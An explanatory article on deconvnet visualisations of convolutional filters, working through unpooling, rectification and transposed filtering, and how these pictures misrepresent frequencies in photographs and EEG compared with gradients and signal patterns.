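# Deconvolution visualisations of convolutional filters and their biases

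## Convolutional filters and the attempt to see what they respond to

A deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, is a tool for studying what the filters in a convolutional neural network respond to. Convolutional networks are machine-learning models that use many layers of small numerical filters to turn an input, such as a photograph or a recording of brain activity, into an answer, such as the name of the object in the photograph. Training sets the numbers in these filters, so anyone who wants to know what a particular filter responds to has to find out afterwards. A deconvnet starts from one response inside the trained network and works backwards layer by layer to produce a picture the same size as the original input, meant to show what caused the response.

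### What a convolutional layer computes

A filter is a small array of learned weights. A convolutional layer slides it over the input, and at each position multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. The grid of these sums is the filter's feature map, and a single entry in it (one filter at one position) is a unit. In the simplest example in Dumoulin and Visin's *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016), a 3×3 filter fits into a 4×4 input in four positions, so the feature map is 2×2. A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of filters, each with its own feature map.

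A simple filter has two weights, −1 and 1. On a row of seven brightness values, 0 0 1 1 1 0 0, it subtracts each value from its right-hand neighbour, which gives the six weighted sums 0 1 0 0 −1 0. The sum is positive where the row gets brighter from left to right, negative where it gets darker, and zero where the brightness stays the same.

The layer then adds a constant, the bias, which is also learned in training, to every sum and applies the rectifier, or ReLU, max(x, 0), which sets negative values to zero. With a bias of zero, the map becomes 0 1 0 0 0 0, which no longer shows that the row got darker again. Many layers then apply max pooling, which divides the map into small windows and keeps only the largest value in each. Windows of two values reduce the map to 1 0 0, which shows that the step up was in the first window but not its exact position.

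The stride is the distance the filter or the pooling window moves at each step. A stride of 2 has the same effect as computing the result at every position and throwing away every other one. Dumoulin and Visin give the width of the feature map as ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, where i is the width of the input, p is the number of zeros added at each end, k is the width of the filter, s is the stride, and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

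Real networks do the same on a larger scale. For *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network on 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. The first layer applies 96 filters of 7×7 pixels to a 224×224 colour image at stride 2, rectifies the result, and pools over 3×3 windows at stride 2, which leaves 96 maps of 55×55. The next layer takes those maps as its input. The receptive field, which is the region of the original input that can affect a given unit, grows with each layer. *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) describes a four-layer network in which the field is 7 pixels wide in the first layer, then 21, 63 and 189, which is wider than the 150-pixel images.

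### Why the first layer is easy to inspect and the rest are not

A first-layer filter has the same channels as the image, so its weights can be displayed as a small colour picture. In the network of Zeiler and Fergus, each first-layer filter has 7×7 weights for each of red, green and blue, 147 in all. The picture also shows the patch of input that excites the filter most. A unit's response before the bias is added is the dot product of the weights and the input patch, and among all patches with the same total energy, the one proportional to the weights gives the largest dot product. The same is true of a filter that slides along a recording in time, except that the picture is a short waveform.

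A second-layer filter, unlike a first-layer one, cannot be shown as a fixed patch of pixels. Its input is 96 feature maps, and it has a separate slice of weights for each. A large weight in slice 17, for example, means that a strong response from first-layer filter 17 at that position raises the output. Substituting pictures of the first-layer filters for these weights and adding them up would not give such a patch, because the rectifier and the pooling come between the layers. A zero in a map can come from any patch with a negative sum, and a pooled value can come from any position in its window. Which pixels matter to a second-layer unit, and with what sign, therefore depends on the input.

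### Frequencies in photographs and brain recordings

Many of the problems with deconvnet pictures concern frequency. Any signal is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its power spectrum gives the energy, or squared amplitude, of the wave at each frequency.

The frequency of a pattern in a photograph is the number of cycles it completes across the image. In a street scene under a clear sky, the broad contrast between bright sky and dark buildings corresponds to one or two cycles, while details such as window bars and leaves correspond to a hundred or more. Low frequencies carry most of the energy. Across natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a wave of 20 cycles has about a hundredth of the power of a wave of 2 cycles.

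Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp, and its frequencies are measured in cycles per second, or hertz. When a person rests with closed eyes, the recording typically has high power in the lowest few hertz. Power then falls steeply, except for one bump near 10 hertz, the alpha rhythm, and little remains by 40 hertz. Like photographs, EEG recordings have far more power at low frequencies than at high ones.

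That slope can mislead someone who tries to characterise a filter. Suppose a filter passes 20-cycle waves at three times the amplitude of 2-cycle waves, which is nine times the power. If a photograph has a hundred times more power at 2 cycles than at 20, the filter's sums still have about eleven times more power at 2 cycles. The filter's weights favour high frequencies, but its output on real photographs is mostly low-frequency.

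When a filter's weights can be viewed directly, it can be useful to know which frequencies they contain. Zeiler and Fergus examined the first-layer filters of the network by Krizhevsky and colleagues that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and found extremely high and low frequencies with little in between. Partly for that reason, they reduced the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2, and classification improved. Because they made both changes at once, the improvement does not show how much the shortage of middle frequencies had hurt classification.

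### Three ways to find what excites a deeper filter

The simplest approach is to run many inputs through the network and pick out those that give the filter its strongest responses. Activation maximisation instead starts with an input of random values and changes it step by step to increase the chosen response. Backward projection, the method a deconvnet uses, keeps one response to a real input and carries it back through the network to mark the parts of that input that produced it.

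The image patches that excite a filter most are real data, but they don't show which part of the image the filter responded to. Zeiler and Fergus give a fifth-layer example in which the top nine patches appear to have little in common. Projecting the responses back to the pixels highlights the grass in the background of each photograph, which a viewer could easily miss when looking only at the patches.

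Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trace activation maximisation back to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. The method does not depend on any particular photograph, but Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, report that its patterns for higher layers tend to be unrealistic and hard to interpret, so practitioners add penalties that push the result towards something a person can recognise. One of these, Gaussian blur, suppresses high frequencies, so any smoothness in the finished image is partly due to the practitioner's choice of penalty.

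### From a learning method to a probe

Deconvolutional networks began as a way for a computer to learn from images without labels. In 2010 Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, set out to find filters f and feature maps z that rebuild an image y when each map is convolved with its filter and the results are added together. Many different sets of maps can rebuild the same image, so the method looks for the set that minimises a cost. For a grey image and the usual settings the cost is

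(λ/2) ‖Σₖ zₖ ∗ fₖ − y‖² + Σₖ |zₖ|

where ∗ stands for convolution. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt image and λ sets its weight. The second penalises activity in the maps and drives most of their entries to zero. This network has no forward pass at all. To get the feature maps for a new image the computer has to solve the minimisation, and Zeiler and colleagues borrowed algorithms from image deblurring to do it. Low frequencies needed an arrangement of their own even then: the group learned the filters on images from which they had removed the low frequencies, and added an extra, smooth feature map to carry that part when they rebuilt ordinary images.

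The 2011 version added max pooling and a way to reverse it. The network records the position of the maximum in each pooling window, and uses these records, called switches, to put each value back in its place. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus were already projecting single fourth-layer activations down to pixels. Projections from the same feature map looked quite different for different images, because each image has its own switches. They saw this as a strength, since it let one filter adapt to many variants of a shape, but it makes it harder to use the picture as a description of the filter.

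In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet without training it. They attached it "just as a probe" to a network that had already learned to classify labelled photographs, and sent a chosen activation back through unpooling, rectification and transposed copies of the network's own filters. The mechanics look much the same as in 2011, but the probe lacks a safeguard. The earlier methods chose their feature maps so that the backward path would rebuild the image, and anyone could measure the reconstruction error. In the probe, the feature maps come from the classifier's forward pass, the backward path is not fitted to anything, and there is no target to compare the picture with. Other methods that explain a model after training share this weakness. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) note in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that such explanations may not follow the true rationale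 of a prediction.

Readers still took the pictures nearly at face value. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) credited Zeiler and Fergus with showing that deconvolutions of the strongest activations reveal "the approximate purpose of each convolution filter".

### Three operations under one name

The word "deconvolution" adds to the confusion. In signal processing it means the inverse of convolution, which attempts to recover the original signal. In the earlier example, the filter turned the brightness row 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 into the differences 0 1 0 0 −1 0, and a running total of those differences, starting from zero, restores the row exactly. Recovery is harder with real data because they contain noise. Where a filter has nearly removed a frequency, the inverse has to multiply what remains by a large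 number, which amplifies the noise too. The standard remedy, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener, uses a smaller multiplier at those frequencies.

In image generators, a "deconvolution layer" enlarges a small map. Radford and colleagues use four of them to build a 64×64 picture from a short list of random numbers. The layer performs a transposed convolution, which multiplies the small map by the convolution's matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Each value in the small map adds a scaled copy of the filter to the larger one. Applied to the six differences, this gives 0 −1 1 0 1 −1 0. The result has seven entries, like the original row, but the bright plateau is gone and only the edges are left. Dumoulin and Visin advise against the name "deconvolution" because the transpose guarantees only the shape of the original input. Radford and colleagues say in a caption that recent papers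 use the name wrongly.

The deconvnet probe also uses transposed convolutions, but its weights come from the classifier under study, whereas a generator learns its weights to make good images. The probe also puts unpooling and rectification between the filters. Shi, Caballero and colleagues (2016) point out in *Is the deconvolution layer the same as a convolutional layer?* that unpooling with remembered positions makes the operation different from an ordinary transposed convolution layer. They also trace how the name "deconvolution" spread from the 2011 paper to the software library Caffe and then, after the success of the visualisation paper, to image segmentation and generation. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) note in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that computing the gradients of any convolutional layer involves a transposed convolution in the backward pass, so the operation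 also occurs in ordinary training.

A deconvnet therefore does not recover the input, and beyond the first layer it does not simply show the filter's weights either. If a reconstruction shows a dog's face in sharp outline, the filter may respond to dogs' faces. But the outline could also come from the switches, which hold positions from that one photograph. Zeiler and Fergus say that the switches make the result resemble a small piece of the original image. The transposed filters might also bring out edges from whatever activation they start with. EEG raises the same doubt about frequencies. A 2021 study obtained reconstructions with nearly equal power at all frequencies, whereas in ordinary recordings power falls steeply as frequency rises. The features or frequencies in a reconstruction could therefore come from the filter, the input or the method.

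## How a deconvnet projects one activation back to the input

Zeiler and Fergus first run an image forward through the trained network and record the switches at each max-pooling layer. They then choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero, including the same filter's responses at other positions. In the top convolutional layer of their network, which has 256 maps of 6×6 after pooling, this leaves one non-zero number among 9,216.

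The deconvnet takes this nearly empty stack of maps and works back through one layer in three steps:

1. Unpooling writes each value at the position that its switch recorded and fills the rest of the pooling window with zeros.
2. Rectification sets negative values to zero. The forward maps have no negative values after the ReLU, and Zeiler and Fergus argue that a valid reconstruction of them should have none either.
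3. Filtering applies the transposed version of the layer's own filters, which gives an estimate of the maps that the layer received as its input.

The output is a stack of maps for the layer below, and the same steps repeat until the signal reaches the pixels. A layer without pooling skips the first step. The deconvnet does not use the biases. Some networks also contain layers that normalise contrast across maps, and the deconvnet passes the signal through these unchanged. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, this has little effect on the pictures.

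Later descriptions don't all give the steps in this order. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) does, but Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021), in *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, list deconvolution, unpooling and rectification, while Qin and colleagues describe the reversed layers as convolution, rectification and unpooling. Most of the difference comes from where each list starts in a repeating cycle. If the chosen response comes from before the pooling layer, there is nothing to unpool, and a positive response needs no rectifying, so filtering is the first step that has any effect.

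Swapping unpooling and rectification also leaves the result unchanged if the pooling windows do not overlap, because unpooling then only moves values and adds zeros. The windows in Zeiler and Fergus's network overlap, so two of them can share a maximum. If unpooling adds the two values returned to that position, 3 and −2 give 1 when unpooling comes first and 3 when rectification comes first.

The end of the cycle matters more because it determines whether the reconstruction can contain negative values. The original order ends with a filter, so the picture can contain them. Taken literally, the order in Truong and colleagues would end by rectifying the reconstructed recording, which would set every negative voltage to zero and so change the recording's frequencies.

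### The filter as a matrix

Sliding a filter over an input is the same as multiplying the input by a matrix, y = Wx. Here x is the list of input values, read row by row if the input is an image, and y is the list of responses before the bias and the ReLU. Each row of W holds the filter's weights at one position, with zeros everywhere else. For a 3×3 filter on a 4×4 image, Dumoulin and Visin write out a 4×16 matrix whose rows each contain the nine weights and seven zeros.

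The filtering step of the deconvnet is z = Wᵀy, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. If an input value contributed to three responses, the corresponding entry of z is the sum of those three responses, each multiplied by the weight that connected it to that input value in the forward pass. W has one column for every input value, so z has the same number of entries as x, but the step is not guaranteed to recover anything else about x.

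The responses add copies of the filter to the output the right way up, although Zeiler and Fergus describe this step as flipping each filter vertically and horizontally. The flip appears only when a program computes the output one entry at a time by sliding a window over the responses, because each entry then uses the weights in reverse order. For a filter of width k, the program must first add k − 1 zeros at each end of the responses, and for a stride of s it must also insert s − 1 zeros between neighbouring responses.

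### A worked example

Take an input of six values, (0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 3), and the filter (−1, 2, −1), which responds to a value that is higher than its neighbours. The matrix W is

```
−1   2  −1   0   0   0
 0  −1   2  −1   0   0
 0   0  −1   2  −1   0
 0   0   0  −1   2  −1
```

Multiplying it by the input gives the responses (−1, 7, −3, −4). The 7, for example, is −2 + 10 − 1. With a bias of zero, the ReLU turns the responses into (0, 7, 0, 0). Pooling in pairs leaves (7, 0), and the switch for the first pair records that the maximum was in the second position.

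We choose the 7 to project back to the input. Unpooling gives (0, 7, 0, 0), and rectification leaves it unchanged. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives seven times the second row of W, which is (0, −7, 14, −7, 0, 0).

The result has six entries and a peak in the right place, but otherwise looks little like the input. The values on either side of the peak were 2 and 1, and both are now −7. The 3 at the end is gone. The height of the peak is not informative either. The part of the input that has the filter's shape is 7/6 of (−1, 2, −1), where 6 is the sum of the squared weights, so the deconvnet returned six times that amount. A filter with larger weights would have inflated it more.

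Keeping all four responses, including the negative ones, would not recover the input. It would give Wᵀ(−1, 7, −3, −4) = (1, −9, 18, −9, −5, 4). No method could recover the input from the responses alone, because the input (100, 102, 105, 101, 100, 103) also produces the same four responses.

A quite different input, (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), gives the responses (−2, 2, −1, 0). Projecting the 2 back gives (0, −2, 4, −2, 0, 0), the same shape as before at a smaller size. Projecting one activation back through one layer always returns a scaled copy of the filter, and the input determines only the copy's size and position. The frequencies in a first-layer reconstruction are therefore those of the filter, and the deconvnet shows nothing that a plot of the filter's weights doesn't.

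### Through a second layer

*Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes how to project back through a layer whose filters have a slice of weights for each map in the layer below. To reconstruct one lower map, the deconvnet convolves every upper map with the matching flipped slice and adds the results. When only one activation is non-zero, the sum has only one non-zero term, so each lower map receives a scaled copy of its own slice.

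Unpooling then moves these values to the positions recorded in the switches, and rectification sets the negative values to zero, which here removes every negative weight in the second-layer filter. The finished picture is a sum of copies of first-layer filters, each multiplied by a positive second-layer weight and placed at the position recorded in its switch.

The projection uses only the switches and the chosen activation's size and position from the forward pass. The network's weights determine everything else. A network without max pooling has no switches, so a deconvnet produces the same image of a given unit for every input, apart from the image's overall strength. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained such a network, with strided convolutions in place of pooling. They used this property to visualise the filters in its first three layers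 without any input image, but the method gave no recognisable structure in the higher layers.

The six-value example also shows how projecting from a second layer can go wrong. Suppose a second-layer filter has weights (1, 1) and a bias of zero. Applied to the pooled values (7, 0), it gives a response of 7, which projects back to (7, 7). The first 7 goes to the second position, as before. The second 7 belongs to a pooling window in which both values were zero, so the window has no single maximum. If the software breaks the tie by choosing the first position, unpooling gives (0, 7, 7, 0). Both 7s are positive, so the rectifier leaves them unchanged, and the reconstruction is (0, −7, 7, 7, −7, 0).

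This shows a plateau two values wide, but the input had a 5 and a 1 there. Half of the plateau comes from a position where the first-layer response was −3. The forward ReLU had set that response to zero, so it contributed nothing to the unit being visualised. Zero responses are common in real networks. Yu and colleagues found that the share of zeros per layer generally rises with depth in two ImageNet classifiers.

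### Three rules at the rectifier

Ordinary backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, would have blocked that second 7. The gradient of a response measures how much the response changes per unit of a very small change in each input value. The gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the forward response was positive, because a small change to a negative response leaves the ReLU's output at zero.

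Let x be the value that entered the ReLU in the forward pass and r the signal that returns to it from the layer above. [x > 0] is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table applies each rule to x = (−1, 7, −3, 4) and r = (5, −2, −6, 3), which cover the four combinations of sign.

| Rule | Signal passed down | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | r · [x > 0] | (0, −2, 0, 3) |
| Deconvnet | r · [r > 0] | (5, 0, 0, 3) |
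| Guided backpropagation | r · [x > 0] · [r > 0] | (0, 0, 0, 3) |

The deconvnet's rule of removing negative signals makes sense if the returning signal is an estimate of a feature map, since feature maps have no negative entries after the ReLU. But the rule does not depend on whether the unit at that position fired. Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation, which also requires the unit to have fired. They still remove negative signals because a negative gradient belongs to a lower unit that reduces the chosen response, and they want the picture to show what increases it. If a filter fires for a bright spot only when there is no edge beside it, either rule would remove some or all of the evidence about the edge.

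In the two-layer example, the gradient rule and guided backpropagation both block the 7 that returns to the position where x was −3. Both then give (0, −7, 14, −7, 0, 0), while the deconvnet gives (0, −7, 7, 7, −7, 0). A true gradient would start from 1 instead of the activation, 7, but this only divides the result by seven, because the reconstruction scales with the starting value under all three rules.

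One way to compare the two results is to divide each by seven, multiply it by the input entry by entry, and add up the products. For the gradient, (0, −1, 2, −1, 0, 0), the sum is −2 + 10 − 1 = 7, which is the unit's response. For the deconvnet's version, (0, −1, 1, 1, −1, 0), it is −2 + 5 + 1 − 0 = 4. In a network made only of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, with all biases at zero, the gradient's sum always equals the response. The deconvnet's sum can differ from it, so the deconvnet's values do not in general divide the response among the input values.

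### How close the deconvnet is to the gradient

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) compares the deconvnet with the gradient layer by layer. At a convolution, both methods convolve the returning signal with the flipped filter. At a max-pooling layer, both send the signal back to the position of the maximum in each window. The switches record that position for the deconvnet, and the gradient goes there because a small change to any other value doesn't affect the output. The two methods differ only at the ReLU, where the deconvnet zeroes negative values in the returning signal, while the gradient zeroes the signal wherever the forward input to the ReLU was negative.

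This makes a deconvnet easy to build. Any software that can train a convolutional network already has the parts, so a programmer has to replace little more than the rule at the ReLU. The visualisation library by Grün and colleagues offers all three rules.

A deconvnet can also project back through the fully connected layers at the top of a network, where every unit has a weight for every value below. Such a layer is also y = Wx, only without the pattern of zeros, so the matrix form does not require restricting the deconvnet to convolutional layers. Yu and colleagues projected back through fully connected layers by treating each one as a convolution whose filter is as large as its input. Simonyan and colleagues, however, concluded that gradient-based visualisation generalises the deconvnet because it can start from any layer, including fully connected ones. Truong and colleagues likewise restricted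 the deconvnet to convolutional layers and used gradients for the classification units.

"Generalises" is also too strong if it suggests that a deconvnet picture is a kind of gradient. The two differ at every ReLU where the signs of x and r disagree, and a deep network has many such ReLUs. Mahendran and Vedaldi call the change at the ReLU "seemingly innocuous" but find it has a large effect on the pictures. Of the variants they compare, only the gradient has an immediate interpretation, as the derivative of the response. The equivalence explains most of the deconvnet's operations but does not give its pictures a comparable definition.

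### One activation, a whole map or a whole layer

To show what a filter responds to, Zeiler and Fergus search the ImageNet validation images for the nine strongest activations in its feature map. They project each one separately and print the nine reconstructions next to the corresponding image patches. Nine examples show more of the variety in what a filter responds to than one would, but they are all extremes. The filter may also respond weakly, for different reasons, to thousands of other images that don't appear in the figure.

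The choice of image can also make a filter appear to change. At eight stages of training, Zeiler and Fergus projected each filter's strongest activation over all the training images back to the input. Some of the resulting pictures changed abruptly between stages, which they attribute to a different image producing the strongest activation.

Everything outside the unit's receptive field is zero in such a reconstruction, so the patch grows with depth whatever the network has learned.

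Some researchers project more than one activation at a time. Qin and colleagues keep the target filter's entire feature map and set the other maps to zero. Zeiler and Fergus also project a whole fifth-layer map in one of their figures. Yu and colleagues keep every activation in a layer to see how much of the image the layer retains, rather than what one filter responds to.

These choices give different results even in a single layer. With the same filter as before, the input (0, 2, 5, 1, 4, 0) gives (0, 7, 0, 7) after the ReLU. Projecting the first 7 alone returns one copy of the filter, (0, −7, 14, −7, 0, 0). Projecting the whole map returns two overlapping copies, (0, −7, 14, −14, 14, −7). The input determines the distance between the two peaks, so the frequencies in the whole-map reconstruction depend partly on where the filter fired.

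In deeper layers, projecting a whole map at once does not give the same result as projecting its entries separately and adding the results. Suppose two activations send 3 and −5 to the same position in the layer below. Projected separately, they become 3 and 0 after rectification, which add up to 3, but projected together they add up to −2, which the rectifier sets to 0. With the gradient, both methods give the same result, because its rule at the ReLU does not depend on the returning signal.

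The last step is to display the values as an image. In the example, an input with values between 0 and 5 produced a reconstruction with values from −7 to 14, and the range of a real reconstruction is just as arbitrary. Zeiler and Fergus note that they artificially enhanced the colour contrast in their figure of filters during training. For print, Mahendran and Vedaldi pass the values through an S-shaped function and set its scale from the 0.5% quantile of the picture's own values. Because such a scale adjusts to each picture, reconstructions from activations of 0.7 and 7 look the same if the switches are the same, so a reader cannot tell from the contrast how strongly the filter responded.

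Stretching the contrast by a constant factor multiplies the power at every frequency equally, which preserves the shape of the power spectrum. An S-shaped function changes the shape because it compresses the largest values more than the small ones. Measuring the frequencies in a reconstruction therefore requires the raw values from before the display step.

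## What the transposed filter does to each frequency

Convolution acts on each frequency separately, so how the deconvnet's filtering step changes single waves determines how it changes a power spectrum. The result is exact for a layer without a ReLU, pooling or stride if the input is long enough that effects at its ends are negligible.

### One filter, forwards and back

In a recording with r samples per second, a wave of f hertz advances by an angle ω = 2πf/r from one sample to the next. The fastest wave the recording can hold alternates between up and down on successive samples, so its ω is π and its frequency is half the sampling rate.

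When a filter slides over this wave, it adds up shifted copies of the wave, each multiplied by one of the filter's weights. The sum is a wave of the same frequency, so the filter can change only the wave's amplitude and position. The frequency response H(ω) is a complex number whose magnitude |H(ω)| multiplies the amplitude and whose angle is the phase shift. If the wave contributes X(ω) to the input, it contributes H(ω)X(ω) to the feature map.

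The transposed filter multiplies by H*, the complex conjugate of H, which has the same size and the opposite angle. This reverses the shift but applies the amplitude factor a second time:

H* · H · X = |H|² X

The round-trip gain of a single filter is |H|². Features return to the right place, but a wave whose amplitude the filter halves returns with a quarter of its original amplitude and a sixteenth of its original power.

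For the difference filter (−1, 1), |H|² is 4 sin²(ω/2), which is zero for a constant input and largest for the fastest wave. This is why the row 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 in the earlier example lost its plateau.

A true inverse divides by H instead, which restores X exactly unless H is zero. A Wiener filter multiplies by H*/(|H|² + ν), where ν is the noise power divided by the signal power at that frequency. The table shows what happens to three waves that enter the filter with amplitude 1, using ν = 0.01.

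| Amplitude in the feature map | After the transpose | After the inverse | After the Wiener filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the inverse multiplies any noise in the feature map by 10 and the Wiener filter multiplies it by 5, while the transpose divides it by 10.

The numerator of the Wiener formula is the transposed filter. If ν is the same at every frequency and much larger than |H|², the formula is close to H*/ν, and the transpose is the best linear restoration apart from its scale. A ν that large means the noise is much stronger than the filtered signal. But the only noise in a feature map computed from a known input is rounding error, so ν is close to zero and the Wiener filter is close to the inverse.

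### Several filters together

If a deconvnet projects a whole layer, the transposed convolution sums the contributions from all the feature maps. Each map contributes |Hₖ|²X, so the round-trip gain of the filter bank is Σₖ|Hₖ|². None of these terms is negative, so the filters can't cancel each other's contributions, and a frequency survives if at least one filter passes it.

A bank of two short filters can return its input perfectly. The filter (1, 1)/2 averages neighbouring values and has a gain of cos²(ω/2). The filter (1, −1)/2 takes half their difference and has a gain of sin²(ω/2). The two gains add to 1 at every frequency.

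For example, the input (0, 4, 2, 0), with more zeros on either side, has averages (2, 3, 1) and half-differences (−2, 1, 1). Projected back, the averages give (1, 2.5, 2, 0.5), a blurred version of the input, and the half-differences give (−1, 1.5, 0, −0.5), which contains the edges. Adding these two projections gives the original input, (0, 4, 2, 0).

Neither map alone gives a close reconstruction of the input. At 100 samples per second, the averaging filter has a gain of 0.98 at 5 hertz, 0.65 at 20 hertz and 0.10 at 40 hertz. The difference filter has gains of 0.02, 0.35 and 0.90 at the same frequencies. Someone who saw only one of these reconstructions would misjudge what the whole layer retains.

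With several input channels, a flat sum is not enough to return the input exactly. A filter applied to red and green adds them into one map, and its transpose sends that map back to both colours, so some of the red returns as green. This leakage between channels must also cancel when summed over all the filters in the bank.

### A flat gain and a flat reconstruction

"Uniform" can describe either the gain or the reconstruction, and for a whole map the two claims are nearly opposite. A flat gain keeps all frequencies in the same proportions as in the input, so if a photograph has a hundred times more power at 2 cycles than at 20, its reconstruction does too.

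To produce a flat reconstruction of this photograph, with equal power at all frequencies, the round trip must have an amplitude gain 10 times larger at 20 cycles than at 2. This cancels the photograph's hundredfold difference in power. With the difference filter, which compares neighbouring pixels, the round trip's amplitude gain on a photograph 224 pixels wide is about 97 times larger at 20 cycles than at 2. The reconstruction therefore has nearly a hundred times more power at 20 cycles than at 2, reversing the photograph's balance between these frequencies.

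The EEG reconstructions of Truong and colleagues had nearly flat spectra, which describes the reconstructions and does not by itself give the gain.

### One activation through a short filter

A standard deconvnet visualisation starts from one activation. With a single layer, the reconstruction is a copy of the filter scaled by that activation, so its power spectrum is |H|² times the activation squared, whatever the input's spectrum X. If the reconstruction starts from the whole activation map, its power spectrum is |H|⁴|X|².

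Suppose the power of a recording falls with the square of the frequency, so that it has 64 times as much power at 5 hertz as at 40. With the averaging filter at 100 samples per second, a reconstruction from one activation has about 10 times as much power at 5 hertz as at 40. A reconstruction from the whole map, with the same filter and recording, has about 6,700 times as much.

The spectrum of a single-activation picture is also broad if the filter is short. Two waves that differ by 4 hertz take a quarter of a second to drift a full cycle apart. Over the length of a much shorter filter, they have almost the same shape, so weights that match one also match the other. A filter n samples long cannot separate frequencies closer than about r/n, where r is the sampling rate. Raising the sampling rate doesn't help, because the same number of samples then covers less time.

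The filters in Truong and colleagues' network are 3 to 7 samples long in time. If the signal were sampled 100 times per second, a 3-sample filter would have a frequency resolution of about 33 hertz and a 7-sample filter about 14 hertz. Distinguishing a 6-hertz rhythm from a 10-hertz one would take a filter about 25 samples long.

A short filter can still remove one exact frequency, although it cannot have a narrow peak there. At 100 samples per second, the weights (1, −1.618, 1) remove a 10-hertz wave completely. But they also weaken a 6-hertz wave, passing it at only 7% of the amplitude they give 50 hertz, the frequency they pass most strongly.

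The limit is looser in deeper layers because each layer combines responses from a longer stretch of input. In the network of Truong and colleagues, the filter and pooling sizes give the six convolutional layers receptive fields of 3, 8, 18, 70, 110 and 142 samples. At 100 samples per second, the last would allow a frequency resolution of about 0.7 hertz.

The reconstruction still consists of copies of the short first-layer filters. If it contains copies of only one filter, its power spectrum is that filter's |H|² multiplied by the power spectrum of the copies' arrangement. Copies at intervals of 10 samples would produce narrow peaks at 10 hertz and its multiples, and the filter's broad |H|² curve would set their relative heights. A sharp peak in a deep reconstruction therefore comes from the arrangement of the copies, which the deeper weights and the switches determine, not from the first-layer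 filter alone.

The same limit applies to photographs. A 7-pixel filter on a 224-pixel image has a frequency resolution of about 32 cycles across the image. First-layer filters of this size can therefore favour fine detail over broad contrast, but they cannot select a narrow band of frequencies in between.

### Why the weights differ from the signal

Even a reconstruction that shows a filter's weights perfectly may not look like the signal the filter detects, because training also adapts the weights to whatever else is in the data.

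Suppose we want a linear filter to measure the strength of a brain process that adds a wave of amplitude 4 at 5 hertz and a wave of amplitude 1 at 20 hertz. Unrelated background activity has a power of 16 at 5 hertz and 1 at 20 hertz. If the background activity at the two frequencies is independent, the best weight for each frequency is the process's amplitude divided by the background power, which is 4/16 = 0.25 at 5 hertz and 1/1 = 1 at 20 hertz.

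With these weights, the ratio of signal power to background power in the response is 2. Weights of 4 and 1, proportional to the signal, would give only 1.12, because they would also let in most of the background at 5 hertz.

There are now three answers to the question of which frequency matters:

| Quantity | 5 hertz | 20 hertz | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude of the signal | 4 | 1 | 4:1 |
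| Weight in the filter | 0.25 | 1 | 1:4 |
| Contribution to the response (weight × amplitude) | 1 | 1 | 1:1 |

A deconvnet picture of one activation shows the filter's weights, so it has 16 times more power at 20 hertz than at 5, while the signal has the reverse ratio. A reader who assumes the picture shows the brain process will get the dominant frequency wrong, even though the filter is optimal and the picture shows it correctly.

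This filter is ordinary. At 100 samples per second, the difference filter (1, −1)/2 multiplies a 5-hertz wave by 0.16 and a 20-hertz wave by 0.59, close to the ratio of 1 to 4. If slow eye movements raised the background power at 5 hertz from 16 to 64, the best weight at that frequency would fall from 0.25 to 0.06, and the reconstruction would change even though the brain process had not.

The distinction comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) point out in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that researchers use linear models for different purposes. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates, which is a different goal from extracting a signal accurately.

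Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert the weights of a linear model into the pattern of the signal. For one output y, the pattern is the covariance of each input with y, divided by the variance of y. In the EEG example, with a process whose strength has a variance of 1, the covariances are 12 at 5 hertz and 3 at 20 hertz, and the variance of y is 6. The pattern is (2, 0.5), which has the correct ratio of 4 to 1. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this conversion to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions.

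Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) apply the argument to the deconvnet in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. Each input in their toy data has two values. The signal changes only the first, in the direction (1, 0), and an unrelated "distractor" adds the same amount to both, in the direction (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly because subtracting the second value from the first cancels the distractor. If the signal is 0.5 and the distractor is 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the response is 0.5. The deconvnet projects this back as (0.5, −0.5), but the signal in the input was (0.5, 0). The second value carries no signal, yet it appears in the picture as strongly as the first.

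The direction of the weights here depends on the distractor. If the distractor changes to (1, 2), the best weights become (1, −0.5), although the signal is the same. If the signal instead moves from the first value to the second, with the original distractor, the weights become (−1, 1), which lie along the same line as the original weights.

The weights do point along the signal when the only distractor is independent noise of equal strength in every input value. In a recording over time, such noise has the same power at all frequencies. In real EEG recordings and photographs, power changes steeply with frequency, so this exception is unlikely to apply to a first-layer filter.

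### Do the weights match the signal in a trained network?

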